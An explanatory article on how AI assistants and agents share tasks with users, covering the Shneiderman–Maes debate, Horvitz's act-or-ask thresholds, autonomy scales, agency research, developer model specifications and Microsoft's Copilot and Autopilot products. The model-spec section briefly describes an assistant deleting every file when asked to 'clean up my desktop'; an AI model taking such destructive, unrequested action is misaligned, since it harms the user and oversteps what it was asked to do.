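# Copilot-style assistance and the user's sense of control over software agents

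## What do researchers mean by an agent, a copilot and a sense of control?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design software that suits them. Since the 1990s, HCI researchers have studied how a person and a program should share a task: who takes the next step, when the software should act without an instruction, and whether people feel in control, and remain in control, when it does. Their work draws on interface design, engineering studies of pilots and plant operators, and experimental psychology. They now have a large new subject to study, because programs built on language models have begun to shop online, repair code and operate a computer's menus and windows for their users.

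An assistant in an email program might read a colleague's message asking to meet on Thursday at three, check the user's calendar and draft a reply that accepts. It could then leave the draft for the user to edit, ask "Send this?", or send the reply and tell the user afterwards. The reply might be worded the same in all three cases, but in the first two the user decides whether to send it, and in the third the assistant decides.

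A *software agent* is a program that takes actions on a user's behalf, and an *AI agent* is one in which a language model picks the actions. *Delegation* means giving a system the authority to carry out a task, with some freedom over how. An *approval prompt* is an agent's request for permission before it takes an action, such as "Send this?" A *copilot* is an assistant that its makers present as supporting a person who stays in charge, so the term describes what they promise as much as how the product works. An assistant that drafts a message and waits for approval easily fits that description, but one that sends messages without asking may not, even if it is called a copilot.

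### The debate of 1997

The alternative to using an agent is to do the task oneself by opening the calendar, looking at Thursday, typing a reply and pressing send. At conferences in January and March 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated which of these ways of working deserved the field's effort. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both sessions. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for *direct manipulation*, a term he had coined in 1982 for operating software by acting on visible objects oneself, with immediate and reversible effects. For example, a person can drag a file into a folder and drag it out again. Maes, whose group at the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, argued for delegation.

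A press release from CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, summed up Shneiderman's side as the view that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". His better argument was that people are willing to take responsibility for the result when they can see what a program is doing and predict what their next action will do. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, perhaps when it would have helped.

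Shneiderman also demonstrated a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a batch of drug arrests, all from one county on one day, which officials had processed together. He argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. This is a good argument about exploration, where people do not know beforehand what they are looking for, but it is much weaker when the task is to send a reply about Thursday at three.

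Maes argued for agents because computer users were overloaded. Direct manipulation, she argued, suited a computer on which every file sat where its user had put it, but the Web changes constantly and nobody arranged it for the person looking at it. The number of tasks also keeps growing, and past a certain workload people have to delegate, as busy people already do with assistants. Better interfaces would not remove this need, because there are some jobs people simply don't want to do. Maes would not repair her own car engine, however good the controls were. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and hold out on price until near the end. This is a fair example of sensible delegation, since the seller hands over the haggling but still sets the lowest acceptable price.

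Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that clever adaptation could happen below the surface, as when a computer decides where on the disk to store a file, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to subject matter, because his users were professionals with orderly data while hers were untrained people on the Web. She also said that she had kept to applications where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong web page, does little harm. Sending an email under someone's name does not obviously meet that condition.

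An accident at the March session illustrated Shneiderman's point about responsibility. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they argued, a colleague was taking photographs with it, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for giving no instructions, and said that some perhaps belonged to the photographer and some to the manufacturer, for poor feedback.

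### Mixed initiative

A *mixed-initiative interface* is a middle ground between doing everything oneself and handing it over, in which either the user or the system can take the next step on a shared task. Writers often credit the term to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. His 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation. His test program, LookOut, read email and offered to schedule meetings. It could act, ask or wait, depending on the expected value of each.

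The term "mixed initiative" is about thirty years older than that. Carbonell (1970), in *AI in CAI*, used it for the dialogue between a student and SCHOLAR, a tutoring program in which both sides could ask and answer questions. Jaime Carbonell worked at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, and his doctoral thesis at MIT was titled *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. In the 1990s, people put the idea to a new use, proposing mixed initiative as a way to settle the dispute between Shneiderman and Maes. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, an article in the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, introduced it against the background of the "well-publicized debates" over agents and user control.

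### Grading the machine's share

Mixed initiative leaves open how much each party does. Engineers had a measure for that, the *level of automation*: how much of a task (sensing, analysing, deciding, acting) the machine performs. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then split the task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic:

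- information acquisition (the assistant collects the message and the calendar entries);
- information analysis (it works out that the colleague wants an hour on Thursday);
- decision and action selection (it settles on accepting);
- action implementation (it sends the reply).

The split matters because a single overall level of automation may not show which functions the machine performs. An assistant that reads everything and never sends is highly automated in the first two functions and barely automated in the last. A voice assistant that obeys "tell her yes" is barely automated in the first two and highly automated in the last. Both do much of the work, but only the voice assistant leaves the user to decide without prompting. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Someone who no longer writes replies now has to check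 them, so they wanted designers to judge a level of automation chiefly by its effect on the performance of the people involved.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
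|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plans and directs the whole job |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent; may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Sets in advance what needs approval; approves or rejects |
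| 5. Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log; can shut the agent off |

To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues imagine the same agent, with the same model and tools, at every level. Each time, the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At level 5, the user makes the request and receives a finished report. A very capable agent can therefore have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background can have a lot. Feng and colleagues place the copilot metaphor at level 1 and OpenAI's product Operator at level 2, although they call the user an "operator" at level 1, so product names are a poor guide to an agent's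 level.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has already adopted all five levels of the 2025 scheme to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter governance for higher levels. However, "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings in different scales. In the 2025 scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent leads, whereas in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a human calls on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, covers the earlier one.

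A more serious problem is that the levels describe the control a design offers, which people may not use. Feng and colleagues raise this at level 4, where they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". A user who approves forty replies a day without reading them has the role of an approver but is in practice an observer. The scheme is conceptual and not based on a user study, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

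### Feeling in control and being in control

*Felt control* is how far users believe or feel that they steer what happens. *Actual control* is how far the outcome depends on what the user chooses or would choose. Suppose the email assistant shows a send button with a ten-second countdown that can't be cancelled, and the reply goes out when the countdown ends whether or not anyone presses the button. A user who presses it may well feel that she sent the message, though pressing it made no difference. Now suppose that last month she wrote a rule telling the assistant to accept her team's meetings whenever she is free. When the assistant accepts one, she may not feel that she did anything, even though the outcome follows from her choice.

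In their 1997 debate, Maes and Shneiderman both conflated feeling in control with having control. Maes wanted an interface in which the user "feels in control or has control", as if either would be enough. Shneiderman argued that his displays made users feel in control and that they could therefore be responsible for their decisions, but this follows only if the feeling is accurate.

Psychologists study the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing events through one's own actions, and have reason to doubt that it is always accurate. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews experiments in which people felt they had caused events they hadn't, or didn't recognize their own actions. When Sato and Yasuda made an event match what participants expected, the participants felt they had caused it, even though something else had. Farrer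 and colleagues made a cursor move at an angle to the joystick movement that controlled it. When the angle exceeded 50 degrees, people attributed their own movements to someone else.

Limerick and her co-authors also separate two things that the phrase covers. The *feeling of agency* is immediate and unreflective, and experimenters usually measure it indirectly, for instance through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. The *judgement of agency* is a person's considered answer when asked whether they caused an outcome, given as a rating or a yes or no. The user who pressed send on a draft she barely read could have a strong feeling of agency over the click and still judge that the assistant wrote the reply. Intentional binding typically works on intervals of less than a second, whereas an agent may work for an hour,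 and Limerick and her co-authors caution that the measure may not suit longer tasks.

"Agency" has yet another sense in the literature on AI agents. Feng and colleagues use it to mean the capacity of software or people to form an intention and carry it out. Under this definition, giving an agent more tools gives it more agency, but that implies nothing about anyone's experience.

HCI researchers have used the words "agency" and "autonomy" loosely. For *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) searched one major conference and five journals for the two terms, found 207 papers, and kept the 161 that discussed human agency or autonomy. Only 58 defined the terms explicitly. Another 47 implied a meaning through related remarks, and in 55 the meaning was less clear or inconsistent. One study of a two-player game tied agency to making decisions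 rather than carrying out orders, but then used "agency" for the chance to shoot monsters, which the players giving the orders wanted more of.

Of the papers Bennett and colleagues reviewed, 80 dealt only with material agency, meaning what people were actually able to do or influence, 46 dealt only with experience, and 33 covered both. A study that looks at only one side cannot find a gap between actual and experienced agency. Bennett and colleagues also distinguish carrying out a task (122 papers) from deciding about it (99), and both from *self-congruence* (41), where an outcome fits the user's values and goals whether or not the user helped produce it. If an assistant agrees to a Thursday meeting without consulting a user who would have agreed anyway, the outcome is self-congruent, though people would disagree about whether to call it control or luck. If the assistant sends a reply she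 would never have authorised, she may be unhappy even though the meeting goes well, which is called *delegation regret*.

These counts need some caution. One author did nearly all of the coding, with a second checking 13 papers, and the search would have missed work that discusses "control" without using either search term. The search dates from May 2022, before the current AI agents existed, so it cannot show whether researchers have since used these terms more precisely.

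Three more terms concern how users treat a system they cannot fully check. *Trust* is the expectation that it will do the task properly. *Reliance* is the behaviour of letting its output or action stand. *Over-reliance* is accepting an output or action that one should have checked or rejected. All three can occur without an agent that acts alone. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at level 1 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, where the AI is only a tool. For example, if the assistant misreads Thursday as Tuesday and the user sends the draft after only a glance, she has over-relied on it, even though it left the sending to her.

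## When should an assistant act, ask or stay silent?

Unwanted help interrupts people, but software that always waits for instructions saves them little work. In his 1999 paper, Horvitz showed how to work out when an offer of help is worth the risk of misjudging what the user wants.

### How LookOut chose

Horvitz's test program, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, a classifier estimated the probability that they would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which Horvitz trained on about 1,000 messages, half labelled as relevant to scheduling and half as not relevant. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment using a date and time it found in the email.

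Even when LookOut did the most on its own, the user still had to check the appointment and save it. If the program could not find a definite time, it showed a whole week instead of guessing an hour. A wrong guess usually left the user near the right page of the calendar. Mistakes therefore did much less harm than they would with an assistant that sends replies.

Timing mattered too, because a window that opens before the user has finished reading is distracting and a late one is of little use. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the calendar themselves. The delay grew with message length along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for long messages. LookOut could use a default delay based on these recordings, fit a new curve to an individual user, or wait for a fixed time the user chose. Horvitz was still studying whether ambiguous dates also slowed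 people down.

His paper opens with twelve principles for such systems. The most basic is that automation should add real value beyond what people can do by direct manipulation. Four concern whether and when to step in. Designers should allow for uncertainty about the user's goal, consider where the user's attention is, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and have the system ask when the answer would settle an important doubt. Another four limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start and stop the service easily, a poor guess should do little harm, the system should do less but do it correctly when uncertainty is high, and users should be able to finish or correct its work. The last three, on working together over time, call for politeness, a memory of recent exchanges, and continued learning from the user's actions. In LookOut, politeness took the form of an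 animated character that could ask its question aloud. If the user was too busy to answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a user receives a message that may call for a meeting. Let G mean that the user wants to schedule something, and let p be the probability of G given the text of the message. The system can act (A) or not act (¬A). Each combination of the system's choice and G or ¬G has a utility, which is its value to the user on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the user does not want to schedule anything.

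The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G)

EU(stay silent) = p·u(¬A,G) + (1 − p)·u(¬A,¬G)

At the threshold, the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms gives:

p·[u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p)·[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants help. The bracket on the right is the cost of acting when the user does not. Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

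p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold is the harm done by an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted action. If the harm and benefit are equal, the system should act whenever p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the system should wait until p is above 0.9. An assistant might therefore be right to open the calendar but wrong to send an acceptance, even though the probability that the user wants the meeting is the same.

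In one example, if the user has the goal the assistant has inferred, acting has a utility u(A,G) of 1 and not acting has a utility u(¬A,G) of 0.3. If the user doesn't have that goal, u(A,¬G) is 0.2 and u(¬A,¬G) is 0.9. Acting therefore gains 0.7 in the first case and loses 0.7 in the second, so the assistant should act only if the probability of the goal is above 0.5. Horvitz pointed out that this threshold should change with the user's circumstances. Someone absorbed in other work suffers more from an interruption, and lowering u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold to 0.56. Someone in a hurry loses more by going without help, and lowering u(¬A,G) from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces it to 0.44.

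Asking is a third option, which Horvitz called dialogue (D). Suppose that a question leads to the right result but lowers its value to the user by 0.2. Then u(D,G) = 0.8, because a wanted action is worth 1.0, and u(D,¬G) = 0.7, because a welcome silence is worth 0.9.

| Response | Utility if the user wants to schedule | Utility if not | Expected utility at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
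| Stay silent | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.71 | **0.75** | 0.79 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | **0.92** |

There are now two thresholds. The system should stay silent when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.71, and act when it is above 0.71. The old threshold of 0.5 no longer matters because it falls within the range where asking is best.

But users may tire of questions. If the utilities of asking fall to 0.6 and 0.5, each question subtracts 0.4 from the utility of the result. At p = 0.5, where a question helps most, asking then has an expected utility of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for either acting or staying silent. Asking is therefore never the best choice, and the single threshold of 0.5 applies again. Even a perfect answer improves the expected result by at most 0.35 in this example, from 0.60 to 0.95, so a question that subtracts more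 than that isn't worth asking at any level of uncertainty.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had worked for several years before LookOut on help that users hadn't asked for. In 1993, Microsoft Research began Lumière, a project to infer Excel users' needs from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes the research prototype and the product that came out of it, the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, whose paperclip character became known as Clippy.

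The team began with an experiment in which experts posed as an experimental help system. While people worked on spreadsheet tasks, an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice was harmful because people took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The expert then took this as a sign that the guess had been right and sent more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally.

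The prototype estimated which of about 40 problems the user might have and how likely the user was to welcome help at that moment. Its evidence included the user searching through menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing recent actions and doing tasks inefficiently. It combined this evidence with any words the user typed into a help query and a stored record of the user's skills. A small window offering help opened when the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold that the user could adjust with a sort of volume control. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and no further offer appeared until the likely topics changed.

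Microsoft left much of the prototype out of the Office Assistant. The product could cover thousands of goals in each application, but in less depth. It kept no lasting profile of users, did not estimate their competence, and considered only a few of their most recent actions. When a user typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. It also lacked the part of the prototype that decided when to offer help, and users saw the results of its inference only when they asked for them.

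Clippy nevertheless became notorious for offering uninvited help, for example with a letter. If this account of the product is right, Lumière's estimate of whether the user wanted help can't have caused those interruptions, because the Office Assistant did not use it. Clippy's failure was therefore not a test of the expected-utility rule. It may be better evidence of the problems with giving beginners and experts the same advice, which is hard to avoid in a product that does not adapt to users' competence.

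The failure does not show that the prototype worked well either. Horvitz and colleagues report no trial of whether people worked better with it than without it. Their experiment had shown that a plausible but wrong suggestion could mislead people even when a human expert had chosen it.

### Where the numbers come from

The derivation is simple algebra, so doubts about the model mostly concern its inputs. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could say whether an unwanted calendar window is worth 0.2 or 0.3. A threshold is easier to choose, but it fixes only the ratio of harm to benefit, and almost any behaviour is rational under some set of utilities. The utilities are also assumed to be the user's own. A company that profits when people use its assistant has a reason to give too little weight to the harm of interruptions,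 and the formula can be applied to the company's values as easily as to the user's.

The probability can be wrong as well. Suppose that, in the example above, the classifier gives a probability of 0.75 to messages for which users want to schedule something only 40% of the time. The system acts, with a true expected utility of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for staying silent and 0.74 for asking. The classifier's overconfidence has made the system choose the worst of the three options.

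LookOut was designed to improve its estimates by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. This is sensible as long as users open it for their own reasons. But people in the Lumière experiment followed advice they did not need, and the experts mistook this for success. Software that learns from behaviour it has prompted could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

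The decision is harder for an agent told to arrange a trip than for LookOut, which had to consider only one goal and one service. The agent may have thousands of possible actions, and nobody can list all the user's goals in advance. In principle, it should still choose the action with the highest expected utility, but this requires a value for every pairing of an action with a goal, which means a million values for a thousand actions and a thousand goals.

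Small uncertainties also add up over a long task. If each step of a 20-step task has an independent 95% chance of being what the user wants, the chance that every step is what they want is about 36%. Yet with the utilities in the table, the agent would never ask, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.71. If it asked at every step, the user would face 20 questions and answer yes to nearly all of them.

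Decision theorists have a partial remedy, called the *value of information*. The system estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its later choices, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A single question about the budget might settle dozens of decisions about a trip, but a question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the system is. Horvitz and colleagues experimented with this idea early in the Lumière project, although their Excel prototype watched users and responded to their queries without asking any questions of its own. The method reduces the number of questions, but it still needs all the utilities.

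### Experiments with unasked help

Researchers have more recently tested how people react to help they did not request. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the timing of help from its content and amount. They recruited 66 people online to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. One group of 22 worked alone. A second group could press a button for help and choose how many moves the computer should make. The third group set a timer before each puzzle so that the computer would make, for example, five moves whenever they did nothing for ten seconds. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, and participants lost one cent per second and five cents per computer move. Their bonus was the average amount left over.

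The helper in this study was a search algorithm that always found the shortest solution, not a language model, so the quality of the help was the same in both groups. Participants chose how much help to take, and the two groups took about the same amount. In puzzles where they used any help, the button group took an average of 24 moves from the computer and the timer group took 21. Neither group got further with the puzzles than the people who worked alone.

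The timer group rated the computer as more helpful, at 5.0 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). It became significant when the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got, but not when they adjusted for the money left. Four of the fifteen adjusted comparisons (five scales with three adjustments each) were significant. The adjusted results are also hard to interpret, because the way help arrives can affect both how much of it people use and how far they get. The study is therefore weak evidence that people prefer help that arrives by itself, and a larger study is needed to confirm it.

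The timer is an unusual kind of unrequested help because the users decided when it would come. One liked "being able to customize when it would jump in". The timer users had control over the timing, and comments like this suggest that at least some of them felt it. They also tended to wait longer for help, which arrived after an average pause of 7.3 seconds, while people with the button pressed it after 4.7. Some people in the button group still wanted a computer that would step in when they were stuck, and one person in the timer group would have preferred a button.

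Luo and colleagues also summarise three earlier studies of AI assistants that offer help unprompted. Chen and colleagues found that such an assistant could make programmers more productive and improve their experience. Liu and colleagues built ComPeer, an emotional-support chatbot that sends messages unprompted. Its users managed stress better and were more satisfied than users of a chatbot that only replied. Kuang and colleagues varied the timing of suggestions to people looking for usability problems in software. Timing made no significant difference to their overall performance, but they preferred suggestions that appeared just after a likely problem. As with the puzzles, timing seems to have affected people's opinion of the help more than their results.

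Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Context*, observed six people doing two short design tasks, one with a language-model assistant called Contextify and one with ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. Contextify lets users divide a long conversation into branches. It also suggests when to open a new branch or return to the main one, but changes nothing until the user agrees. One participant ignored the suggestions when he was confident, but welcomed them when he had no idea what to do. Another liked them while she was brainstorming, but did not want them once she had settled on a direction. A third believed AI could handle everything.

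Six participants are too few to show how common each attitude is, but their differences fit Horvitz's point that the value of an interruption depends on the user's state. The differences also make it unlikely that one set of default utilities would suit everybody, or even the same person all afternoon. Two participants said they would seldom think of organising a conversation into branches unless something prompted them. An assistant that only responds to requests wouldn't help them with this, because they wouldn't think to ask.

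### Do people want to be asked?

Horvitz's model weighs the information gained from a question against the bother to the user. He expected that asking before a wanted action, u(D,G), would typically be worth less than simply performing it, u(A,G). But someone may want to make a decision even when the assistant could predict it perfectly. For that person, u(D,G) is higher, and asking is better than acting even when the action is certain to be wanted (p = 1). The model can represent this preference if somebody supplies the utilities, but it does not predict who will have it or for which tasks.

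Some participants in these studies did care about deciding for themselves. People in Luo and colleagues' unaided group said that if they had an assistant, they would want to keep control of more than 80% of the moves, and one connected this with a sense of accomplishment. But they were describing an imaginary assistant, and people solve puzzles for satisfaction, so this preference may not extend to tasks like scheduling meetings, which few people do for that reason.

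Being asked may also not be enough for such people. One of Li and colleagues' participants worried that an overactive assistant would leave him clicking "accept" on ideas he should have worked out himself, a worry that also applies to the approval prompts of current agents. Another disliked having to accept or reject a suggestion immediately and wanted to put it in a separate branch for later. Neither study compared the same action with and without asking first, so neither can show how much people value being asked for its own sake.

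### The developers' written rules

Language model developers publish written guidance on these choices, but without utilities or thresholds. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wanted the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to the value of information, since a question is most useful when its answer could change the action. OpenAI also called for extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In Horvitz's terms, an unwanted action has low utility in these cases, so the threshold for acting should be high, though the phrase "as appropriate" leaves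 the model to decide how high.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The company therefore does not want its models to ask about every gap in their instructions.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and reports that the model should now check with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when a new opportunity arises that they might want. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.

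One passage in the new version, which Mowshowitz quotes, concerns a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it may not act as if the user had already changed their mind just because it expects them to. Horvitz's rule has no such restriction. LookOut acted on a prediction of what the user wanted once the probability was high enough, whereas OpenAI asks its models to leave some decisions to the user however predictable they are. The restriction can't apply to everything, because a model that fills in missing details is also acting on predictions about what the user wants. Telling a detail from a decision is hard, and people may disagree about whether a 7 a.m. flight is a detail the model can fill in or a decision it should leave to the user.

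OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level, where users could not override it, to user level, where they can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. LookOut's users could likewise lower its thresholds, but they risked at most an unwanted window. Under another rule, which remains at root level in the revised Spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test or a simulation.

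Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is called a constitution. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. An approach based on character relies more on the model's judgement about whether a question is worth the interruption. This could work better in situations that the rule-writers didn't foresee, but it also makes it harder for users to predict when the model will ask them something. Shneiderman wanted predictability from software more than anything else in 1997.

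Neither kind of document guarantees what a model will do. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German AI publication KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and says readers can find out how well the models follow it only by using them.

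## What does the word "copilot" lead people to expect?

Most users never read a Model Spec or a constitution, but they do see a product's name. Before they try an assistant, a name like "copilot" can suggest what the assistant will do and what it will leave to them.

### From GitHub Copilot to Autopilot

GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, released a preview of GitHub Copilot on June 29, 2021. It completed code as programmers typed, and GitHub presented it as a partner in pair programming, in which two people write a program together. *From copilot to co-existence*, a 2026 essay on the blog Making Science Public, traces the word from there. In 2023, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave the name to assistants in Windows and its office software and renamed its Bing chatbot Copilot. The news site Ars Technica counted roughly a dozen such products. By June 2026, the first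 three examples under "copilot" in the online Merriam-Webster dictionary came from writing about AI, but the dictionary still defined a copilot as a qualified pilot who "assists or relieves the pilot but is not in command".

Researchers adopted the word too. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) sorts the uses described by staff at a national laboratory into two kinds, "copilot" and "workflow agent".

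Microsoft has since added other names for products that take action. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork* introduced a service that helps Copilot "take action, not just chat". In June, Microsoft (2026) announced "a new category of agents called Autopilots", which stay active in the background and do not need a prompt for each action. The first was called Scout. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that by September the company was launching a Copilot app with an "Autopilot" feature.

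That feature began to reach customers in an early-access programme on November 17. According to Microsoft (2026), Autopilot can follow up on emails, watch a team's channels and run a whole supplier review, including contacting people for updates. Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's systems and a "named manager", and the logs record its actions under its own name. Users decide what work it takes on, and it "can check" with them before key actions, though that wording doesn't guarantee that it always will. Quickenden (2026), in *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, describes the progression from the user's side: Copilot works with you, Cowork completes a task you give it, and Autopilot keeps working towards a goal.

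Autopilot is still part of the Copilot app, and Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) also calls it an "AI teammate". One user can therefore be a pilot, a teammate and a manager in the same program, and these roles involve quite different amounts of supervision.

### The case for the metaphor

The fullest defence of the word comes from two Microsoft researchers, Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, the designer of LookOut. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, argue that it implies a partner with five characteristics:

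- it works under human direction and oversight;
- it can hold a fluent conversation;
- it has some agency and motivation of its own in pursuing shared goals;
- it can work on a broad range of problems, with specific skills that add to the pilot's;
- it can back up the pilot by monitoring the situation and taking over tasks when needed.

They consider the human's authority the most important of these. The pilot makes the critical decisions, gives the copilot tasks and takes them away, and is ultimately responsible for the flight.

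Sellen and Horvitz want a clear hierarchy because it makes explicit who is accountable, not because they think people always make better decisions. They accept that machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. But they note that people often take the blame for accidents with badly designed systems. Calling the user a pilot could make this worse, because it makes the user responsible even when they have no realistic chance of noticing a mistake.

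Unlike the 2023 preprint, the published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* says that people may prefer automation without detailed oversight when the stakes are low and they understand the AI's behaviour and goals well. This exception is sensible, but much everyday office work might meet those conditions, so it could cover a large part of what people use these assistants for.

### Four lessons from aviation

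Sellen and Horvitz also use the metaphor to bring in decades of automation research, starting with "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's short 1983 paper on industrial plants and flight decks. They draw four lessons.

As a system does more of a task, its operator spends more time monitoring it, which people are bad at. In a classic study, even highly motivated people struggled to concentrate for more than about half an hour when watching for rare events. When autopilots first appeared in aircraft, some specialists suggested that computers should monitor the pilots, rather than pilots monitoring the computers.

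Someone whose attention has been elsewhere may not understand the situation well enough to take over. In 1985, an engine failed on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747. Sellen and Horvitz write that reliance on the autopilot contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet out of control.

Bainbridge found it ironic that operators need their skills most when the automation fails, but lose them through lack of practice while it works. This applies to diagnosing problems as well as to flying by hand. Airlines therefore train pilots in simulators with deliberately introduced faults. Offices have no obvious equivalent for people who have stopped writing their own reports.

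Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output without questioning it. Some pilots accepted whatever the autopilot did, while others failed to act because it had not alerted them. Sellen and Horvitz connect this with deference between people. Investigators of the 1977 accident at Tenerife airport, the deadliest in aviation history, cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their KLM captain as a contributing factor.

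Apart from Tenerife, this evidence concerns autopilots. It is a good reason to worry about automation under any name, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether "copilot" is the right name. At Tenerife, the problem was that a human crew had too much respect for the hierarchy that Sellen and Horvitz want AI systems to reinforce. A captain can exercise authority more safely when the copilot is willing to object.

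Their advice to designers includes keeping users active in the work, showing new users examples of both correct and incorrect output, and displaying the system's confidence in its output. They also suggest considering when the AI should check the human's work, as a spelling checker does, rather than the human checking the AI's, as is usual.

### How much like a copilot?

An airline copilot has trained on the aircraft, holds a licence, can fly the plane alone if the captain falls ill, and must speak up when the captain makes a mistake. AI assistants fit some parts of this description better than others.

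Software copilots are trained, though in a different sense from pilots, and they don't need a licence to draft emails or edit spreadsheets. A captain who has never met the copilot can rely on the licence, whereas a user has to learn from experience what an assistant does well. That experience can quickly go out of date. For example, Microsoft's Copilot by default chooses among several companies' models for each task, so a user may not get the same model that did well on an earlier one.

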